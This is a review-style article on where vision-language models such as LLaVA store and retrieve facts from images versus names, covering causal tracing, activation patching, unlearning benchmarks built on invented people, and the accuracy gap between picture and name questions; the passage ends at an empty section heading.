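# Visual and Textual Knowledge in Vision-Language Models: Locating, Separating and Selectively Editing It

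## Visual and textual knowledge in a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so a user can get many facts from it in two ways. To learn someone's profession, for example, the user can ask about the person by name, or upload a portrait and ask "What is this person's profession?" Researchers want to know whether answering from text and answering from images depend on different parts of the model, and whether a developer can change or remove one ability without losing the other.

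The answer matters for knowledge editing, which changes a specific answer of a trained model without changing its other answers. It matters at least as much for unlearning, or erasure, which changes a trained model so it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Much of the motive for unlearning comes from privacy law. European and Californian rules recognise a right to be forgotten, and retraining a whole model without one person's data is prohibitively expensive, as Liu, Dou and colleagues point out in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024).

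### From a photograph to an answer

Clara Schaefer is a fictional software engineer who lives in Munich and keeps a parrot named Kiwi. Liu and colleagues invented her for their benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, and gave her a computer-generated portrait. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, on her profile and 499 others. Afterwards the model could state her profession when shown the portrait.

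How the portrait reaches the language model depends on the design. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, distinguish two families. In models such as Flamingo, extra cross-attention layers feed image information into the language model's layers. In models such as LLaVA, a small network converts the image into vectors that the language model reads alongside the words. Basu and colleagues studied the LLaVA type, which had stronger benchmark results at the time.

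In LLaVA, Clara's portrait first enters the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. The projector, a much smaller network, then maps these vectors into the language model's input space. Each projected vector is called a visual token, and the language model processes it like a word. An image becomes 576 visual tokens in LLaVA and 729 in multi-modal Phi-2, the other model that Basu and colleagues examined. The vision encoder and the projector form the vision module.

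The language backbone is the language model that reads the visual tokens and the text and writes the answer. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, write the whole chain as *L*(*W*(*V*(image)); question), where *V* is the vision encoder, *W* the projector and *L* the backbone. If the user asks "What is Clara Schaefer's profession?" without a picture, the chain reduces to *L*(question). A text question never passes through the vision module, so no change to that module can alter its answer. Changing the backbone, however, can alter the answers to image questions, because they all pass through it.

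The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers that every token's vector passes through. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block adds its output to the vector. Attention moves information between positions. At each token, several attention heads work in parallel, and each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies in a weighted mix of their information. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

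The intermediate values in that computation are the activations of the block's neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the vector. Earlier studies of text-only language models suggested that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts, so several editing methods rewrite an MLP matrix.

In the question "What is this person's profession?", only the image identifies the person. Basu and colleagues call the words "this person" a visual constraint, meaning that they refer to an entity in the image and the model has to retrieve information about that entity to answer correctly. Attention must therefore carry information from the visual tokens to later positions, and eventually to the last token, where the backbone computes the probabilities for the next word. If the question names Clara instead, the text tokens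 contain her identity from the start.

### Recognition and recall

Visual knowledge lets the model recognise an entity from its appearance. Researchers usually measure it with image questions, which show the entity in a picture (visual question answering, or VQA, in the papers). Textual knowledge is the set of facts about an entity that the model can give in reply to a text question, which names the entity in words (QA). Huo and colleagues make much the same distinction between the visual attributes that a model has learned to associate with a concept and the factual knowledge in its language backbone.

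The usual measure does not fit the definition very well. An image question about Clara's profession tests both identification, in which the model recognises her, and extraction, in which it recalls the fact about her. A wrong answer can come from either step. Asking "Who is this?" comes closer to testing identification alone. Some pictures also show the answer without the model having to recognise anyone, such as a portrait of a doctor with a stethoscope.

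Sample outputs that Liu and colleagues print for Clara's portrait show how much this matters. After one erasure method, the model replied "Clara is a software engineer." The question had not included her name, so the model could still recognise her face and recall her profession. After another method, the model replied that the person was an environmental scientist. Liu and colleagues mark that reply as a successful erasure, which it is for their benchmark's purposes, but it doesn't show whether the model had stopped recognising the face or still recognised it and recalled the wrong profession.

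### Three hypotheses and what they predict

One possibility is that the model stores visual and textual knowledge in separate modules. The vision module would hold whatever the model can report from Clara's portrait, and the backbone would hold whatever it can report from her name. Editing the vision module would then change only the image answers. Changing Clara's profession to "architect" in the backbone would change the text answer, but the image answer would still be "software engineer". Such complete separation seems unlikely in a LLaVA-type model, because the backbone generates every answer. However, different layers or neurons within the backbone could still serve the two kinds of question.

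Alternatively, the model may have one store of facts and two routes to it. The backbone would hold a single record of Clara's profession, reachable from her name or her face. Rewriting that record should change both the text and image answers about her profession. Cutting the route from her face should remove every image answer that depends on recognising her, whether about the profession, the city or the parrot, but leave the text answers intact. This fits Huo and colleagues' account, in which training on images with questions links visual concepts to knowledge the backbone already has.

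The third hypothesis is that the model stores visual and textual knowledge together in shared weights. The same weights would then help recognise Clara, recall her profession and answer questions about other people. An edit strong enough to remove the image answer should also damage the text answer and some answers about other people. Edits could be more or less selective, depending on how well the editor chose the weights.

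Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, come nearest to this view. They observe that erasing knowledge with image questions often leaves it available to text questions, and they attribute this to entangled knowledge. Yet they also argue that images and text activate distinct neurons, which is in some tension with that explanation. If a portrait and a name activate different neurons, that is a form of separation that an editor could exploit. Nor does the observation favour entanglement, since separate stores, or two routes to one store, would also let knowledge survive in text after erasure with images.

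Altering the vision module cannot show whether visual and textual knowledge are stored separately, because text answers stay unchanged in any model of this design. A better test is to edit a fact in the backbone using text and then ask about it with an image. If the image answer also changes, the model probably uses the same stored record for both kinds of question. If it does not, the model may use separate records, or the edit may have reached only the pathway that starts from the name.

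### What a clean visual erasure must pass

Suppose a developer wants the model to stop recognising Clara but to keep its textual knowledge about her. Huo and colleagues set three requirements for such an erasure. The model must fail on image questions about the target, still answer text questions about the target correctly, and keep its general visual abilities. Their set of knowledge to preserve also covers image and text questions about other entities, so the test has four cells, one for each combination of question type (image or text) and subject (the target or other entities).

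The table shows the test with Clara as the target and Amelia Kuznetsov, another invented person from MLLMU-Bench, as an example of everyone else. The percentages are average accuracies that Huo and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, before and after gradient ascent. This simple erasure method reverses training on the examples to be forgotten, making the correct answers less likely. Huo and colleagues applied it using only image questions.

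| | Image question | Text question |
|---|---|---|
| Target entity (such as Clara) | Must fail: 45.8% → 43.2% | Must survive: 38.4% → 32.5% |
| Other entities (such as Amelia) | Must survive: 45.2% → 45.0% | Must survive: 37.5% → 32.2% |

Gradient ascent fails the test. On the image questions, it causes a loss of 2.6 points on the targets and 0.2 on everyone else, which on its own would suggest a weak but selective erasure. On the text questions, however, the losses are 5.9 points on the targets and 5.3 on everyone else. Although the procedure used pictures throughout, it harmed textual knowledge more than the visual knowledge it was meant to remove.

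The four cells do not cover every requirement. Huo and colleagues define general visual ability with questions about the target's image that are unrelated to the target. For example, the model should still be able to give the colour of Clara's jacket when asked about her portrait. A method that stopped the model from using that image at all would pass in all four cells but fail this requirement.

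### Erase the face, or everything

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning in a vision-language model should preserve textual knowledge. Huo and colleagues aim to remove the visual patterns linked to an entity while preserving the textual knowledge in the backbone, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on images of the entity. Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on pruning, want to remove both kinds of knowledge. When a model fails on image questions about a person but still answers the text questions, they call this "imbalanced unlearning" and treat it as a defect to repair, whereas Huo and colleagues count it as success.

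Each goal suits a different request. A private person who asks a company to delete their data presumably wants the model to forget their address as well as their face. A politician's biography is public, so a developer might want to keep the facts and remove only the model's ability to recognize the politician in a photograph. The disagreement also affects how to read published scores. In their main results, Liu and colleagues average each score over image and text questions, which makes sense if scores on both should fall. But the average cannot show whether a method passed the four-cell test, because a large fall in one column can hide a small fall in the other. They report image and text scores separately in a later analysis.

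### Benchmarks built on invented people

Most erasure experiments follow a common protocol. Researchers fine-tune an existing vision-language model on profiles of invented people, training it further on portraits, questions and answers until it has learned them. They then divide the people into a forget set and a retain set. They try to erase the model's knowledge about the first while preserving its knowledge about the second. After applying an erasure method, they question the model about both sets, and usually about real people too, to check whether the method has damaged other knowledge.

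Because Clara is invented, researchers know exactly which examples taught the model about her. They can also train a comparison model without the forget set to show what perfect forgetting would look like. But a short fine-tuning run can store a profile only in the weights it updates, and these may not be the weights that hold what a model learned about real people during its original training. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) instead uses real-world knowledge in its benchmark, UNLINK-VL.

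*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses all three benchmarks that recur in this literature. One of them, MLLMU-Bench, has 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, with forget sets of 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the invented people (25, 50 or 75). Liu and colleagues, who created the benchmark, report 14 questions per profile, half with the picture and half in text alone, but their statistics table lists 20,754 questions for 1,153 images, or 18 per image. Of these, 11,530 are multiple-choice, 4,612 call for a free answer and 4,612 ask for a missing word or phrase. The multiple-choice examples have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything would score about 25 per cent by guessing. A separate test set uses altered poses and reworded questions to check that the model has forgotten the person and not merely one photograph. Liu and colleagues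 ran their own experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, with the stated aim of removing both visual and textual information.

Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR*, added faces to TOFU, an older text-only benchmark about 200 invented authors. The text half of CLEAR keeps TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 per author. The visual half has 3,770 images with captions instead of questions. The forget sets contain 2, 10 or 20 authors. Two further sets, one of celebrity faces and one of general visual questions, test for side effects. CLEAR also requires both kinds of knowledge to be erased, so the model should neither answer questions about a forgotten author nor recognise the face. When Huo and colleagues use CLEAR, they score the visual half by accuracy and the textual half by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, so the visual and textual columns of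 a four-cell table are not on the same scale.

*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is close to MLLMU-Bench in size and subject. Its 653 profiles cover 500 invented and 153 real people, according to the project page. It differs in how it pairs questions. In their slides, Wang and colleagues say they link each piece of knowledge to both a text-only question and a question with text and image, using multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer tasks. Their published comparison of erasure methods uses LLaVA-1.5-7B. Because the same fact appears in both forms, the design suits the four-cell test better than CLEAR's does. However, the alignment scores are higher when a model forgets or retains a fact consistently in both forms, so an erasure that removed Clara's face and kept her biography would score badly on them.

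## Causal tracing of the layers that restore an answer

If different layers of the backbone handle pictures and names, researchers should be able to find them through localisation, which means identifying the layers, attention heads, neurons or weights that a given answer depends on. One method is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the researcher corrupts the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores values from an intact run, a few at a time, to see which ones bring the answer back.

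### Three runs of a text model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) developed the method on GPT-2 XL, a text-only model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but replace one vector with its saved value from the clean run and let the later layers compute their outputs as usual.

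The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | |
| Restored at "Needle", layer 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
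| Restored at "Needle", layer 40 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Restoring the vector at layer 15 recovers 0.30 of the 0.50 that the noise removed, so the vector must carry much of the information about the Space Needle that later layers use. Restoring the same token at layer 40 does almost nothing, because attention has already copied the corrupted information to the end of the prompt.

The noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues recovered 8.7 percentage points by restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. They then tested the MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring the output of any one block had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP blocks around layer 17 recovered 6.6 points, while the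 attention blocks recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also tested the role of the MLP blocks. They again restored the vector at the last subject token, but this time held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. They took this as evidence that MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same MLP site, in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, in all four of the newer text models it covers, two of which do not generate text from left to right.

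### Noise on a picture

Researchers have applied causal tracing to vision-language models much less often, as *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built the first tool for it in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added noise to all 577 image vectors in BLIP, an older model whose question encoder reads the image through cross-attention. They used questions about colours, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 26% for locations and 3% for counting.

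Averaged over 200 questions, restoring a layer had much effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder that writes the answer. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that its final layers may override the earlier ones. Overriding seems likelier to be at least part of the explanation, because each layer of the question encoder reads the image again, and the image stays noisy in the restored run. Later layers can therefore corrupt a vector that was restored early. These traces cannot locate stored facts, because the answers, such as the colour of a cow, are visible in the picture.

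To locate stored facts, Basu and colleagues first tried corrupting the input with noise and then restoring the original activations. The subject of a text question usually takes up fewer than five tokens, but in LLaVA they had to corrupt 576 visual tokens as well as the words that refer to the image, such as "this building". Even restoring ten layers at a time did not bring back the answer. They attribute this to the amount of noise, which is plausible because later attention blocks still use the hundreds of corrupted vectors around each restored one.

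Causal tracing can still work when noise is applied to every visual token, however. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a protocol for Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, InternVL3 and Llama-3.2-Vision that adds enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. It scores each restoration by the difference between the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the correct and incorrect answers. This scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because a logit can change a lot while the probability stays near zero. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 7, but an answer that starts at 0.01% only reaches about 0.07%. A trace that records probabilities, as Basu and colleagues' does, would show almost no change.

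Another, more general objection to noise is that a model never sees such inputs in training, so its behaviour on them may not be typical. Researchers can avoid noise in text models by swapping the subject for a related one. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) proposes an equivalent for images, using a pair of natural pictures that differ in one meaningful property.

### Changing the question and keeping the picture

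Basu and colleagues' method, MultiModalCausalTrace, corrupts the question and leaves the image unchanged, with no added noise. In the clean run, LLaVA receives a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" For the corrupted run, they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer requires the image and the probability of "Seattle" should fall. They then copy MLP or attention outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure the indirect effect as Meng and colleagues did.

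The window is the number of neighbouring layers copied at once. A wider window restores more of the clean computation, which makes it easier to recover the answer but harder to tell which layer was responsible.

Basu and colleagues assembled VQA-Constraints, a set of 9,700 questions about natural photographs. One part comes from OK-VQA, an existing set of general-knowledge questions about images. Another asks for a film by the director in the picture. The rest are facts that Meng and colleagues had used, rewritten to refer to a picture ("This person is a citizen of?"). GPT-4 marked the referring words in most of the questions, and the team checked the markings. The appendix lists 5,000, 1,500 and 1,200 questions for the three parts, which adds up to only 7,700. There are also 650 questions with a second, textual constraint, such as the year in "Name a movie directed by this director in year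 2006?"

Some of these questions don't depend on recognising a particular entity. For example, to answer the OK-VQA question "What flavor is this pastry?", the model needs to know what different kinds of pastry look like.

### Early layers and late visual tokens

Basu and colleagues recovered LLaVA-7B's answer by restoring MLP outputs in layers 1 to 4, at the words that refer to the image. In the text-only LLaMA-7B (the Vicuna version, on which LLaVA is built), the effective layers were 4 to 7. Restoring one layer at a time was enough in LLaVA, while the text model needed a window of at least 5 layers. Restoring early attention blocks also had some effect in LLaVA, though a weaker one with single layers. Multi-modal Phi-2 showed the same early-layer pattern. Basu and colleagues concluded that vision-language models retrieve information from earlier layers than text models do, and draw on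 less stored memory to answer an image question.

The difference is modest. Layers 4 to 7 are still in the first quarter of a 32-layer model, although Basu and colleagues call them middle layers. The two models also differ in their weights, not only in whether they receive a picture, because LLaVA's training altered its language backbone. Testing LLaVA itself on the text questions would have isolated the effect of the picture.

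For questions with two constraints, Basu and colleagues found that a broader range of layers mattered. When they restored values at the textual constraint ("2006"), both early and middle layers contributed, and restoring the answer took a window of at least 6 layers. They take this to mean that the model uses more of its stored memory when it has to satisfy both constraints.

Causal tracing does not show how information from the image reaches these layers, so Basu and colleagues also calculated attention contributions. The contribution of token *j* to token *i* in one layer is

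*a*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>h</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub><sup>h</sup> (*x*<sub>j</sub> *W*<sub>V</sub><sup>h</sup>) *W*<sub>O</sub><sup>h</sup>

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, and *A*<sub>ij</sub><sup>h</sup> is the weight that attention head *h* gives to token *j* when it updates token *i*. The matrices *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> convert *x*<sub>j</sub> into what the head adds to token *i*, and the sum runs over all heads in the layer.

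The image contributed most to the referring words in LLaVA's first attention layer, mainly through the last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens. Information then moved from the referring words to the end of the question in layers 16 and 17. Contributions in those two layers were higher when LLaVA answered correctly, but they predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.63 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). The model's own confidence in its answer reached 0.76.

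Basu and colleagues suggest that the last visual tokens may summarise the image information relevant to the question. However, the content of these tokens cannot depend on the question, because they come before it in the input, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the vision encoder never receives the text. They could still hold a general summary of the image. Their large attention contribution may instead be due to their position, since they are the visual tokens closest to the text. A large contribution also does not show that the answer would change without it.

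S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced vision encoders in *Where To Look?* and found evidence that visual tokens can carry information about parts of the image outside their own patches. They compared each token's causal effect with the overlap between its patch and the object in the query. The correlation was 0.06 in CLIP, over 100 samples, and about 0.05 in LLaVA-1.5. Some highly causal tokens did not overlap the object at all. However, their overlap measure divides the shared area by the combined area, so a patch entirely inside an object 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Their main example of a mismatch is a token with an overlap of 0.049, which could therefore be entirely inside the object.

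### A stored fact, a face or a reference

The early-layer result has several possible explanations, because the corrupted run contains the same photograph as the clean one. Suppose the photograph shows the Space Needle, and restoring the layer 2 MLP output at "this building" in the run that asks about the Taj Mahal raises the probability of "Seattle". The restored vector may contain facts about the Space Needle. It may contain only the tower's identity, inferred from its appearance, and later layers then recall the city. Or it may indicate only that the question is about whatever is in the picture. Later layers could then recognise the tower from the intact visual tokens and recall the city.

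A restored reference would explain both differences between LLaVA and the text model. In a text question, only the name identifies the Space Needle. Once the researcher corrupts it, the restored values have to supply the landmark's identity, which may take several layers. In LLaVA, they only have to supply the meaning of "this building". The vectors in the first few layers still largely reflect the words at each position, so copying an early MLP output also partly reverses the word swap. The trace could therefore appear earlier and need a narrower window even if LLaVA stored its facts in the same layers as the text model.

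*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) gives some support to this reading. It divides LLaVA-1.5 into stages, assigning layers 1 to 4 to visual grounding and layers 5 to 13 to combining the words with visual features. Basu and colleagues associate the same first four layers with stored information. They did change LLaVA's answers by rewriting an early MLP matrix with an editing method called MultEdit, but a successful edit does not necessarily mean that the layer held the original fact.

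Activation patching can separate a reference from the content it leads to. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B has to work out which panel of an image a question refers to, then answer from that panel. The experiment copies activations from a source run into a target run with a different image and question. The model should give the source run's answer if a copied activation holds the content of the source panel, but should look up that panel in the target image if the activation holds only the choice of panel. The paper reports the second result for several kinds of patch. Its questions are about panels rather than facts, but the same approach could show what LLaVA's early layers supply.

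The simplest version for a landmark question would keep the wording fixed and replace the photograph of the Space Needle with one of the Taj Mahal. Both runs would ask about "this building", so the restored values could not be supplying the reference. The researcher could also ask for the building's name. Layers that restored the city but not the name would be better candidates for where the model recalls the fact.

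### Traces with the question held fixed

Other researchers have kept the question fixed and corrupted the image with noise. None of them reports the effect that Basu and colleagues found in the MLPs of the first four layers, at the words that refer to the image.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to the picture before it entered the vision encoder. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a given object was present in each of 500 photographs. The MLP effects were at the visual tokens showing the object in the early layers, at the word for the object in the middle layers, and at the last token in the deeper layers. Attention at the last token had its strongest effect in the middle layers, and in a separate measurement the last token's attention to the object rose sharply around layer 15. The questions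 only test whether the model can see an object, so the traces provide little evidence about where it recalls facts.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used factual questions, and their results for LLaVA come closest to contradicting those of Basu and colleagues. They added noise to the visual tokens, choosing the strength separately for each model. They used gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each block, a shortcut called attribution patching that avoids rerunning the model for every block. They measured the change in all the next-word probabilities, not just that of the right answer. For each model, they averaged the results over 100 questions it had answered correctly.

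In the text-only backbones, Venhoff and colleagues found the familiar early site at the name and a later one at the last token. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B showed only the later site when they answered from an image. On this evidence, LLaVA relies on later layers for image questions than its backbone does for text questions, the opposite of what Basu and colleagues concluded. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the LLaVA models recognise the entity too late to use the early MLP blocks. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B showed both sites with images, so those models seem to use similar layers whether they answer from a picture or a name.

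*Where Identity Lives* (2026) traces image and text questions within the same models, rather than comparing LLaVA with a separate text model. In LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the MLP effects were at the visual tokens for image questions and at the name for text questions, and they peaked at different depths. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that MLP blocks act on the visual tokens, but it is hard to reconcile with Venhoff and colleagues, who found no early site in their LLaVA models. The estimation method or the choice of questions could explain the difference. All of the studies, including Basu and colleagues', find that attention brings the relevant information to the last token in the middle or later layers.

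LLaVA and newer designs also differ when researchers disrupt layers instead of restoring them. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) reports the effect of adding noise inside the backbone while models answer MMBench's general visual questions. LLaVA with a Vicuna backbone lost 13.4 points with noise in layers 0 to 7 and 19.8 points with noise in layers 16 to 32. The later range covers about twice as many layers, so the larger drop doesn't show that each late layer matters more. Native models, which learn from images and text together from the start, lost more from early noise than from late noise. Early-layer results from one design may therefore not apply to another.

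All these methods intervene on activations, but editing a model requires changing its weights. *Where Identity Lives* connects the two with a weight-transplant experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Transplanting the MLP weights alone recovered most of the effect of transplanting two types of module, and most of the gain came from the early-to-middle layers that causal tracing had identified. In that model, at least, the layers where restoring activations matters seem to overlap with the layers whose weights matter.

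## Asking for the same fact with a picture and with a name

Causal traces give conflicting results about which layers LLaVA uses to recall a fact from an image. Other researchers ask the model for the same fact twice, once with a photograph of the entity and once with its name, and count how often it answers correctly each way.

A model can answer a question about a picture wrongly because it fails to identify the entity or because it fails to recall the fact. Researchers therefore first ask the model who or what each picture shows, and keep only the entities it names correctly. If it still answers fewer questions correctly from the picture than from the name, the failure must occur after recognition. Researchers can use this paired design to find cases where the model identifies the entity from the picture and recalls the fact from the name, but fails to combine the two steps.

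### PopVQA

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built the PopVQA dataset for this purpose in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. It has 15,395 pairs of entities and images, of which 63.6% show celebrities, 18% landmarks, 14.6% paintings and 3.8% brand logos. They chose entities with many page views because models are more likely to recognise them. Each entity has at least two questions, generated from Wikidata with templates. "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" becomes "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" They left out questions that anyone could answer by looking, such as those about eye colour, but a model can still guess some of the remaining answers from visual clues. For example, a national team shirt suggests an athlete's native language.

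The table gives each model's accuracy on the entities it identified, averaged per entity. LLaVA-MORE-8B uses a newer backbone than LLaVA-1.5-7B and comes with either a CLIP or a SigLIP vision encoder.

| Model | Entities identified | Correct from name | Correct from image | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% | 16.3 |
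| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% | 4.3 |

All five models did worse with the picture than with the name. When a question asked for a spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, which suggests that the model had identified that person but had not recalled the relative.

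The filter removes most of the entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified only about 6% of them and Qwen2-VL about 20%, so each row describes a small and different set. Qwen2-VL's results also varied a lot by type of entity. Its gap was 12.5 points for celebrities and 1.5 for landmarks, but for paintings it did 16.8 points better with the image, perhaps because seeing a painting helps it guess. Without the paintings, its overall gap would be about 7 points.

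### When the identity reaches the question

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the layers in which the LLaVA models identify the entity. They ran a model on two pictures, for example one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, and asked it to name the subject of each. At a chosen layer, they copied the vectors of all the visual tokens from the Spotify run into the LeBron James run. If the model then answered "Spotify", later token positions must still have been getting the identity from the visual tokens after that layer. If it answered "LeBron James", the identity must already have reached those positions.

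In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answer switched abruptly at layer 20 of 32. The switch came at about layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and layer 24 with CLIP. In a second experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking attention from the text to the visual tokens throughout the second half of the layers destroyed identification, while blocking it in only the last third had little effect.

These experiments show when the identity reaches the text tokens, but the visual tokens may contain it much earlier. To check, Cohen and colleagues took the visual-token vectors from an early layer and held them fixed through layer 20, so the backbone could no longer process them but the text tokens could still attend to them. With the vectors fixed from layer 0, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the entities with SigLIP and over 30% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and reached similar rates only when the vectors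 were updated until layer 13. For many entities, then, the image vectors contain enough information to identify the subject well before the question tokens use it.

### Too few layers left

Cohen and colleagues' hypothesis comes from research on text-only models. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer and then recall the spouse. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposes that models fail on such two-hop questions when they finish the first hop so late that the remaining layers can't carry out the second. It tests this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, giving the model another pass through the layers in between. With the best choice of layers, this could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers.

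An image question has the same structure, with recognition as the first hop. Cohen and colleagues argue that LLaVA uses so many layers to identify the subject that too few remain to recall the fact.

Cohen and colleagues' own data complicate this explanation. They divided the entities that LLaVA-MORE recognised into those it could still name with the image vectors fixed from before layer 5, and those that needed more processing. If a shortage of layers caused the gap, it should have been smaller for the first group. It was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP. The first group did slightly better proportionally, with image accuracy at 59% of name accuracy against 55% for the second group with CLIP, and 56% against 50% with SigLIP. By either measure, most of the gap remained even when the visual tokens held the identity early. Cohen and colleagues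 suggest that attention may not carry the identity to the question early enough, in which case the bottleneck would be the transfer rather than recognition.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, offer a reason for a late transfer. They argue that the model processes the text first and uses the image later, because visual tokens arrive from the vision encoder already rich in meaning, while words need the backbone's early layers to build up context. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, they copied visual-token vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, and the predictions barely changed. Doing the same with text tokens changed the predictions drastically. This is fairly weak evidence, since the model may have finished extracting information from the image by layer 15, and the test question asked how many objects were in the picture.

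### Questions the model can already answer

Models get many PopVQA questions wrong even when the question names the entity, so the dataset includes facts they may not know at all. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) excludes such facts. It tests seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families on everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. It keeps a question only if the model can identify the subject, can answer given both the picture and the name, and cannot answer given an uninformative image and no name.

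The models then answered 84.7% of the questions correctly from the name and 42.05% from the picture. The filter favours the name, because it kept only questions the model had already answered correctly with the name present. That probably explains some of the 43-point difference, but hardly all of it.

The widest gap was for handwritten digits. The questions were sums such as "5 + 17", and accuracy fell from 98.7% when the digit was typed to 31.3% when it appeared in the image. The model had already shown that it could read the digit, and the sum didn't require recalling any fact about it. So the difficulty seems to extend beyond factual recall to other ways of using what the model has recognised.

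### Which models show the gap

Venhoff and colleagues ran the paired test on 14 models with up to 124 billion parameters. They generated 15,000 questions about Wikipedia images, dropped those whose subject the model misidentified, and continued until each model had answered 1,000. They gave the named version to the text-only model that each vision-language model was built from. Models trained on images from the start have no separate text-only model, so the same model answered both versions.

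Eleven of the 14 models did worse with images. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B scored the same both ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did 4 points better with images. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama-4-Maverick lost 3 or 4 points, and differences that small could partly be chance. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the small gap in the Qwen models to their much longer training on images.

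With a separate text model, as in Basu and colleagues' traces, the gap could reflect both lost knowledge and failed access, because training on images may have erased some facts from the backbone. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both questions of the same model.

Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal values, to identify the pictured entity from the vectors at the question tokens. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have little or no gap, the probes did well in all layers. Like the patching experiments, these probes measure the layer at which the entity's identity reaches the question tokens.

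They attribute LLaVA's problem to the identity arriving too late for the early MLP blocks. This differs slightly from Cohen and colleagues' explanation, which is that too few layers are left by the time the identity arrives.

### What closes the gap

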